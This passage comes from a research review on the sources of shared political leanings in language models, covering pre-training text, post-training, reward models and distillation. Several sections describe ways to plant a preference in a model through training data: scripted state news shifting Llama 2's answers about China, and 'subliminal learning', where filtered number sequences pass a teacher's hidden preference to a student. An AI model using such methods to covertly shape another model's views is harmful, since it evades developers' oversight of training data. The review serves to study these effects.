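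The team then continued pre-training Llama 2 13B on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the state, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX. Each version then received the same post-training in English. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's. Other state news and ordinary web pages had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

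The comparison between two kinds of state news is the strongest part of the design, because both kinds covered similar events in the same language. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to commercial models. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese, so a few thousand articles could have had an unusually large influence, and the experiment added them at the end of pre-training instead of mixing them in from the start. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer became more favorable, not by how much.

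Commercial models behave as this experiment suggests they would. When Waight and colleagues asked the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, a judge model rated the Chinese answer as more favorable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this, so the two competitors probably share the bias because of the text available to both. That text may also partly explain why Lim and Röttger found American models more positive about Chinese issues in Chinese. In 37 other countries, most of which have languages spoken mainly within their borders, models tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation.

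The web text that models share differs by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available in Uyghur. No single government controls so much of the text in English, so the skew there must have other sources.

A November 2026 experiment tested for biases more like the left–right ones in IssueBench. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen 3 models on 52,304 articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Both sets covered the same subjects but treated them differently. The trained models then debated the propositions of the Political Compass Test with simulated users for five turns, while other models recorded whether the trained models accepted the user's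 arguments.

After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one, after adjusting for other differences between the debates. After training on Grokipedia, the gap was −1.2 points, or close to zero. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The original models also had this lean, and a fairly small amount of Grokipedia text was enough to remove it.

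Accepting a user's argument is different from taking a side unprompted, so the Grokipedia versions might still write essays in favor of gender-inclusive language. Text that a model sees last may also affect it more than the same text spread through trillions of words. A direct test would be to pre-train two models, one on an ordinary web corpus and one on a politically balanced version of it, give both the same post-training, and send them IssueBench's neutral requests.

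## What do post-training and company instructions change?

The rival explanation is that a model comes out of pre-training roughly neutral, or too incoherent to have a stance, and acquires one in post-training. On this view, models have similar biases because developers post-train them in similar ways and with similar aims.

An early result seemed to support this. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed the chat models left of center but did not place the base models there. However, about 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, and the software that sorted the answers matched a human reading 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models. Rozado therefore called the base-model results inconclusive.

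### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made a more careful comparison by testing seven base models, each alongside the chat model that the same company built from it. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5).

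The models read short descriptions of invented incidents between two real countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. One side blames a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The models chose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers tested all 28 pairs of eight countries, swapping the roles and the order of the names. They based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually reversed their choice when the question was reversed, as a model with a real preference would.

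The scores are log-odds. The China score is the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

Qwen's base model scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Its chat model scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favor. The preference extended to invented countries, where Qwen favored "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and disfavored "Bretherland" (−1.03), so remembered facts about China's conduct can't fully explain the preference.

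| Chinese-made family | Base model | Chat model | Chat model, after writing its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

The three Western families moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. If that counts as moving toward their makers' side, six of the seven families did so, all except Yi. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also considers the size of the shifts puts the chance at about 3%.

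Chat models don't always favor their makers' side, though. Mistral is a French company, but its chat model disfavored France in English (−1.46) and favored it only in French (+0.45).

Another problem is that GLM's base model scored much lower than the other six, which ranged from −0.73 to −0.15. That low score accounts for GLM's apparent shift toward China. Bladon and Bent suspect that this "base" model had already learned from instruction-style examples, in which case the comparison isn't really before and after post-training. Without GLM, five of six families moved toward their makers' side, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance more than one time in five.

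The results also depend on the forced choice. Qwen's preference for China was much weaker when it had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first. Its score fell to +0.84, and it chose China only about as often as the other country. Writing is also the behavior that IssueBench measures. The other three Chinese models all scored below zero, so Qwen was the only one that clearly favored China. All four are small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

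### What a neutral base model may be hiding

A base model can score near zero because it has no preference or because it isn't responding to the story. Bladon and Bent averaged the results over both orders of the countries' names, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out. A model that always answered "A" would therefore score exactly zero and look impartial.

Qwen's base model put almost all its probability on the two permitted letters, so it had at least learned the answer format. Mistral's put only 0.04% on them, so its score is nearly meaningless. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may sometimes reveal an existing bias rather than create one. They also can't tell whether any company intended the shift, so the claim in their title is stronger than their evidence supports.

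In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) designed a test better suited to base models, which are good at continuing documents. They showed a model 60 policy questions with one Swiss parliament member's answers, then had it predict that member's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 members and seven questions. They defined a model's bias on a question as its average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of members who said yes.

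For Llama 3.1 70B, post-training changed the bias by less than 10 percentage points on four of the seven questions. The biggest change was on whether it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. About 30% of members agreed, while the base model predicted 51% and the chat model 3%. Haller and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the bias, but 51% is close to what a model with no information about members' views would predict. Post-training may have turned uncertainty into a confident "no", rather than a traditional view into a progressive one.

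### How both explanations can be true

The evidence for pre-training in the previous section mostly concerned policies such as welfare and environmental protection, on which the web contains much one-sided text. The web has no such text about an imaginary airspace dispute between Canada and Indonesia. Bladon and Bent's scenarios also exclude Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which they expect Chinese models to have the strongest preferences. A base model could therefore be biased on welfare policy and still be neutral in their test.

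The best evidence on the policies themselves comes from OLMo 3, whose developers published the data for every training stage. Ceron and colleagues found 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its SFT data and 4.46 in its DPO data, compared with at most 2.55 in the pre-training corpora. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pre-training data.

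The post-training data leaned the same way as the pre-training corpora on all eight policies. The lean was significantly stronger in the supervised fine-tuning data on five of them, including welfare, environmental protection and migration. This is consistent with models acquiring a weak lean in pre-training and a stronger one in post-training, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models.

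The DPO ratio is harder to interpret than the SFT ratio because DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers. If both answers lean left to the same degree, the pair does little to push the model further left, even if the data as a whole look lopsided.

The reward model also connects the two stages, because developers usually build it from a pre-trained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built from Llama or Gemma. The study recorded the score each one gave to hundreds of possible answers to 54 versions of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

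The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual success and ability, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built from Llama scored "Freedom" highest and the one built from Gemma scored "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pre-trained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

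These differences between model families don't line up with left and right. Llama-based models ranked words about both fairness and authority higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But if every company's base model slightly favors one side of a political issue, the reward models built from them may share that lean, even if the people who supplied the preference data were evenly divided.

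### Which stage of post-training sets the stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances during post-training. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each on one of two SFT datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat is a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied many of IssueBench's prompts. Alpaca is a set of model-written tasks and answers. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o labeled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

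Training the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca produced different stances. WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. A Qwen model diverged in the same way. Of the relevant examples in the datasets, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

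This could help explain why recent models, such as GPT and Grok in the Swedish study, differ so much in how often they take a side. Neither OpenAI nor xAI has published its SFT data, so this is conjecture. The experiment is less helpful for explaining which way a model leans. Alpaca's answers tended to support whatever the topic was, which may reflect an agreeable style more than a political view.

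Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization and concluded that it changed stances minimally, but the size of the change in their figures varied by topic and method. For abortion, no label's share moved by more than 13 points. For climate change, the supportive share rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 points with PPO, and 27 points with SimPO.

The researchers attribute the generally small effects to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in tone, length or style. To check this, they created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer on each side of the issue. With these pairs, DPO moved the model strongly toward the preferred side if the model already leaned that way, and only part of the way if it didn't. PPO, which penalizes a model for moving far from its SFT version, still had almost no effect. So preference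 optimization can change a stance, but probably only if the judges consistently prefer one side.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for full-sized commercial models. It compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pre-training. The two versions of each model behaved much alike on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating. None of the tests concerned political issues. Both versions also shared the same pre-training, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of SFT.

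### Can general aims produce stances on particular issues?

Graders looking for kindness may prefer text that favors gender-inclusive language, so a company can produce a model that favors such language without having a policy on it.

Developers train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that trying to remove the lean works against the purpose of the training. For Hagendorff, being harmless means in practice avoiding hate speech, exclusion and answers that reinforce inequality, aims that progressives emphasize. Conservatives tend to give more weight than progressives to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and Hagendorff finds no mention of these in developers' guidelines. Being honest means siding with scientific consensus on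 subjects such as climate change and vaccines, a consensus the far right rejects more often.

The argument makes a left lean more likely but not inevitable. A rule to avoid harm doesn't settle an issue until someone decides which harms count. Opponents of abortion consider it among the gravest harms, so the same rule could produce a model that opposes it. Supporters of the death penalty can appeal to fairness toward victims. How a model applies words like "harm" and "fairness" probably depends on the graders' views, the examples in the SFT data and the pre-training text.

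A developer can also ask for balance. Hagendorff quotes Meta as aiming to make Llama able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Google presumably wants Gemini to be harmless and honest too, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave both sides in the *Post*'s test. Whether a balanced answer is better than a left-leaning one is a separate question of values, and Hagendorff takes a firm position on it.

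### Is some of the lean just accuracy?

The part of the argument about honesty is easier to test. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four collections of facts and falsehoods, including science questions and statements based on Wikipedia. Very little of this material was political, and they removed the political material they found.

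They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually larger for larger models. Röttger and colleagues cite this as a sign that training models toward goals nearly everyone accepts can lead to bias on contested issues.

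If the lean only reflected accuracy, it should be strong where the facts favor one side and absent where the disagreement is moral. The table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated from Fulay and colleagues' regression, so negative numbers favor the left. The last column is for three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data. The two columns have different scales, so only the signs and the comparisons within a column are meaningful.

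| Topic | Trained on truthfulness | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Labor unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The accuracy argument is strongest for climate change, because human activity is warming the planet and a model that denied it would be wrong. The models trained on truthfulness favored the left-leaning statements about climate, but the gap was three times as large for labor unions, whose merits are much less settled by fact. Accuracy also can't resolve the whole climate debate, since people who accept all the science can still disagree about how much to spend on cutting emissions, and how soon.

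The death penalty comes closer to a purely moral issue. Facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions matter, but people who agree on them can still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die. On this issue, the models trained on truthfulness favored the right-leaning statements. The IssueBench models clearly oppose the death penalty, so training for truthfulness can't have produced their stance. The reward models trained on preferences favored the left-leaning statements, so preference data is a more likely cause.

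It isn't obvious why training a model on basic science would affect how it rates statements about labor unions. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the true statements shared a writing style with the left-leaning ones, and found that this could explain the result for only one of the four datasets. They leave the cause open but suggest that the models may have drawn on what they learned in pre-training. Pythia's pre-training corpus leaned left, so Pythia may have learned to associate left-leaning statements with reliable sources. Training it to reward truth, an apparently neutral aim, may then have brought out that association.

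### One guideline in Grok's instructions

Instructions that a company adds after training can push a model away from the usual pattern. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" button asks Grok for background on a post. X has published the prompt behind the button, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* used it to test Grok on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times, making three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labeled each claim by the side it supported, if any.

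Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

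The prompt contained four guidelines for a good answer, and the team removed them one at a time. Only the third made a significant difference to the tilt. It said that Grok should "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.) Including this guideline increased the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

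The guideline doesn't mention abortion or conservatives. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream one and looked for facts against it, although the experiment can't show which words in the guideline caused the effect. Like the training in Fulay's experiment, the guideline is meant to promote truth, but here the result favored the right. All the posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, so the guideline might have little effect on posts about taxes or carbon emissions. The team also used xAI's programming interface rather than the button.

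Instructions may be less effective against a preference that comes from training. Bladon and Bent told Qwen's chat model to "answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". Its odds in China's favor fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1 on the question of which country acted more justifiably.

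## Do models grow alike by learning from one another or by growing larger?

Shared web text and similar aims in post-training could make two companies' models alike even if the companies worked independently. But developers also train their models on text that other companies' models wrote or graded. A stance that one company happened to give its model could spread to other companies' models this way.

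Suppose a popular chatbot argues against the death penalty. A rival developer might have it write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the new model would then imitate any essays against the death penalty among them. The developer might also have the chatbot grade answers for preference optimization. If it gave higher marks to essays against the death penalty, the new model would learn to write more of them, even if other models had written the graded essays. Even if the developer does neither, people post the chatbot's essays online, where the developer's next web crawl collects them.

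The shared lean can't have begun with models learning from model-written text on the web. The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, dates from 2020, about two years before ChatGPT, and it leans the same way as newer corpora on all eight policies that Ceron and colleagues examined. Model-written text may have strengthened the lean since then, but the study's counts don't separate such text from text written by people.

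Copying between companies is hard to document because most developers don't publish their post-training data. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) mentions OpenAI's allegation that ChatGPT served as a teacher for a DeepSeek model, but an accusation by a competitor is weak evidence. DeepSeek-v3 was also the model least like the others in IssueBench, so any copying didn't make it especially similar to them. OLMo 2 is a better case to study because the Allen Institute for AI has described its training data in detail.

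### How much of OLMo 2's training came from GPT-4o?

The institute post-trained OLMo 2 using a recipe developed for Tülu 3, another family of open models. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 939,344 examples for supervised fine-tuning. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the two OLMo 2 models in IssueBench (7B and 13B) used 939,104. The difference of 240 matches the number of "hardcoded" examples with hand-written answers in the Tülu 3 set, so the two sets are probably otherwise the same. The table is based on this assumption.

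| Who wrote the answers | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: math problems and exercises in following exact instructions | 249,920 | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o: replies to safe and unsafe requests | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4: real conversations from WildChat | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Python programs | 34,999 | 3.7% |
| Paid experts and volunteers (two datasets) | 16,632 | 1.8% |
| Other public datasets, with various or unstated writers | 487,553 | 51.9% |

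OpenAI's models therefore wrote at least 43% of the answers. But solutions to algebra problems are unlikely to affect what a model writes about the death penalty. The WildChat conversations matter more, because they include ordinary requests for essays and opinions. IssueBench also took many of its prompts from WildChat, so OLMo 2 may have learned from GPT-4's answers to some of the same messages that IssueBench's issues and templates are based on.

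The 100,000 WildChat conversations probably included few political answers. About 1.8% of the opening messages that Röttger and colleagues started with passed their filters as political, a rate which would make about 1,800 of these conversations political. Still, in the experiment by Waight and colleagues, 6,400 news articles were enough to change what Llama 2 wrote about China's government.

The Tülu 3 team removed answers that contained information about models or their developers. This hides where the text came from but doesn't remove the opinions in it. Some traces of its origin also seem to have survived. The OLMo 2 team noticed that synthetic examples mentioning a cutoff date were associated with odd habits, such as beginning answers with "As an AI language model". They filtered out these examples for the later 1B and 32B models, but the two models in IssueBench had already been trained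 on the unfiltered set.

GPT-4o had an even larger role in preference optimization. The OLMo 2 team took about 367,000 prompts for the 7B model and 378,000 for the 13B, and collected answers from a pool of 20 models, including GPT-4o and two of the Qwen models in IssueBench. GPT-4o then rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. For each prompt, the team used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

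None of these four qualities is political, but Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained only on truthfulness tended to favor left-leaning statements. GPT-4o's ratings could have a similar slant. Researchers could label the stances of the preferred and rejected answers to check whether any such slant pushed OLMo 2 toward one side.

Developers may not notice if their choice of judge affects a model's politics. The Tülu 3 team compared five judges, three OpenAI models and two Llama models, on the same 10,000 prompts and answers. The models trained on their ratings had nearly identical average scores on standard tests, from 56.6 to 57.3. Those tests covered subjects such as math, general knowledge and safety, but not political stances. The team chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and convenient.

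IssueBench offers only slight evidence that GPT models influenced OLMo 2. The two OLMo models favored 66 and 67 issues and GPT-4o-mini favored 67, while the other seven models favored between 50 and 62. But Qwen-2.5-72B's average distances to American voters are about as similar to GPT-4o-mini's as OLMo-2-13B's are. The comparison is also indirect, because OLMo 2 learned from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and IssueBench tested neither.

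Training on another model's answers doesn't reliably copy its biases. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) reports that student models' social biases changed after training on a teacher model's answers to neutral prompts, but not always toward the teacher's biases. A student could even become less biased after training on a more biased teacher's answers. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base model on two different sets of model-written answers and got different stances. What a student learns depends on what people asked the teacher, as well as on the teacher's own stances.

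### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Removing every political answer from the training data might not stop a stance from spreading. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they call subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the subliminal learning procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes answers "cat", even though they fine-tuned it only on numbers.

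Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when the teacher and student shared the same base model. Their theory, as summarized in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), is that two models with the same starting weights (the initial values of their parameters) respond to training in similar ways. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also moves its weights toward the teacher's, and the student can pick up the teacher's preference as a result. The theory doesn't guarantee this for a student with different starting weights.

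Later experiments have found some transfer between unrelated models, but it is much weaker than when teacher and student are the same model. Tang and colleagues compared small Pythia and OLMo students with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's preferred animal than any control did. Among those students, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The difference was smaller for OLMo, where the gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and corpora.

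*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar test across companies. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Before training, the Llama student had named cats in none of 1,000 answers.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. It also disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they updated all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

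Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for why competing companies' models are alike, since companies that train their own base models normally start from different random weights. It could matter more within a company, or among the many models built on the same open base model. Text that states an opinion openly, such as an essay against the death penalty, can influence a model from any family even without shared weights, because the model can learn to imitate the words.

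Ordinary text with no stated opinions may fall in between. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through natural language, even after researchers had filtered out references to them. An experiment from October 2026 suggests that social and political opinions can spread similarly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, began with survey questions that most members of one group answered differently from most members of another. One pair of groups was Democrats and Republicans, and the other pairs differed in education or religion. For each pair, the researchers made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then post-trained base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on these sets.

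The models generally exaggerated the imbalance in their training answers. On reworded versions of the training questions, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would typically side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The preference also carried over to new questions, though less strongly. If real post-training works the same way, a new model that copies a mildly slanted chatbot could end up more slanted than the original. But a second round of supervised fine-tuning, this time on balanced answers, brought the models back to about even.

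Liu and colleagues then used the Llama models as teachers for smaller Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The training data contained tasks but no opinion questions, yet the students acquired their teachers' preferences. This is the most direct evidence that opinions can pass between model families even when the students aren't trained on political answers. But the researchers had deliberately trained the preferences into the teachers, and they measured preferences with multiple-choice questions. A commercial model's milder leanings might not transfer as well, or might not show up in essays.

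### Do larger models have more similar values?

Models could also become more alike by becoming larger and more capable. Röttger and colleagues didn't design their study to test the effect of size, but they noticed that larger models in the same family had clear stances on slightly more issues. The difference between the smallest and largest models was 12 issues for Qwen, four for Llama and one for OLMo.

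Most of this increase came from issues that the larger models treated neutrally. The number of issues on which they took a side hardly changed, going from 100 to 98 for Llama, 91 to 95 for Qwen and 105 to 106 for OLMo. The stance distributions barely changed either, although the largest Qwen model has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The smallest models in IssueBench were already much like the others, so greater size could not make them much more alike.

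In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect using a different method. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required 23 models to say which of two they would prefer by answering A or B. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders.

They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to want it. Because models don't always choose consistently, the utility of outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

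P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' capability by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models had more coherent preferences, and their utilities were more similar to one another. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

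Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 proposals for American policy, including the abolition of the federal death penalty. They compared the models' utilities with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, as simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. The models clustered tightly, which they consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

A common objection is that the models had no way to express indifference. Part of the original study compared the lives of people from different countries and found that GPT-4o valued some nationalities much more than others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated those comparisons with a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could call their options equal or say that the answer depends, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

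The forced choices are still meaningful, since random choices wouldn't produce a coherent ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models, and a single ranking predicted 92% of their choices between policies. But a forced choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a slight one that the model follows every time. It would also hide the kind of neutrality that IssueBench found on many issues.

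Models' stated preferences may also be a poor predictor of their behavior. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries changed with the context they were working in. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues found that models' stated values agreed almost perfectly, far more than people's do, but that the models often didn't behave in line with them. The comparison with people covers only stated values, so it doesn't show that models' essays are more alike than people's.

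The growing similarity could also come partly from less noisy answers. Suppose two models' true preferences have a correlation of 0.9. If half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If 5% is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.86. Small models answer less consistently, so they could look different even if their underlying preferences were almost the same.

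Even if the similarity is real, capability may not be the cause. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause, in which case larger models would be learning the same material more thoroughly. More capable models also tend to be newer, and newer models may have trained on more text from other models. The study didn't vary these factors separately. In the Swedish version of IssueBench, six far more capable models differed widely in how often they took a side, so greater capability doesn't seem to make models converge on every aspect of a stance.

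### How to tell the explanations apart

The clearest test of copying would be to fine-tune several copies of one base model on the same prompts, using answers written by people for one copy and by a different company's model for each of the others. Each copy would then respond to IssueBench's neutral requests. With 250 templates for each of the 212 issues, that would take 53,000 answers per copy.

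At least one teacher should have unusual stances. Nearly all models oppose the death penalty, so if a copy trained on GPT's answers opposed it too, the stance could have come from GPT or from the base model. But a copy trained on Grok 4.3's answers might begin to favor requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, as Grok did in the Swedish study. If the other copies didn't, it would almost certainly have learned this from Grok.

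No published experiment of this kind seems to measure stances in essays. Liu and colleagues come close, but their teachers' opinions were artificial. Elbouanani and colleagues also come close. Their Qwen models stopped being more receptive to left-leaning users after training on Grokipedia, which Grok wrote. This shows that one company's model can change the political behavior of another's through openly published text, although here the text removed a common lean instead of spreading it.

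To isolate the effect of grading, researchers could keep the answers the same and change only the judge. Tülu 3 already describes models trained this way with five judges, so researchers would only need to test such models' stances. To test the effect of model-written web text, they could compare base models trained on pages collected before and after ChatGPT's release, though public opinion and the news also changed in those years. To test the effect of size, they would need to train small and large models on identical data, then check whether models from different families become more alike as they grow.
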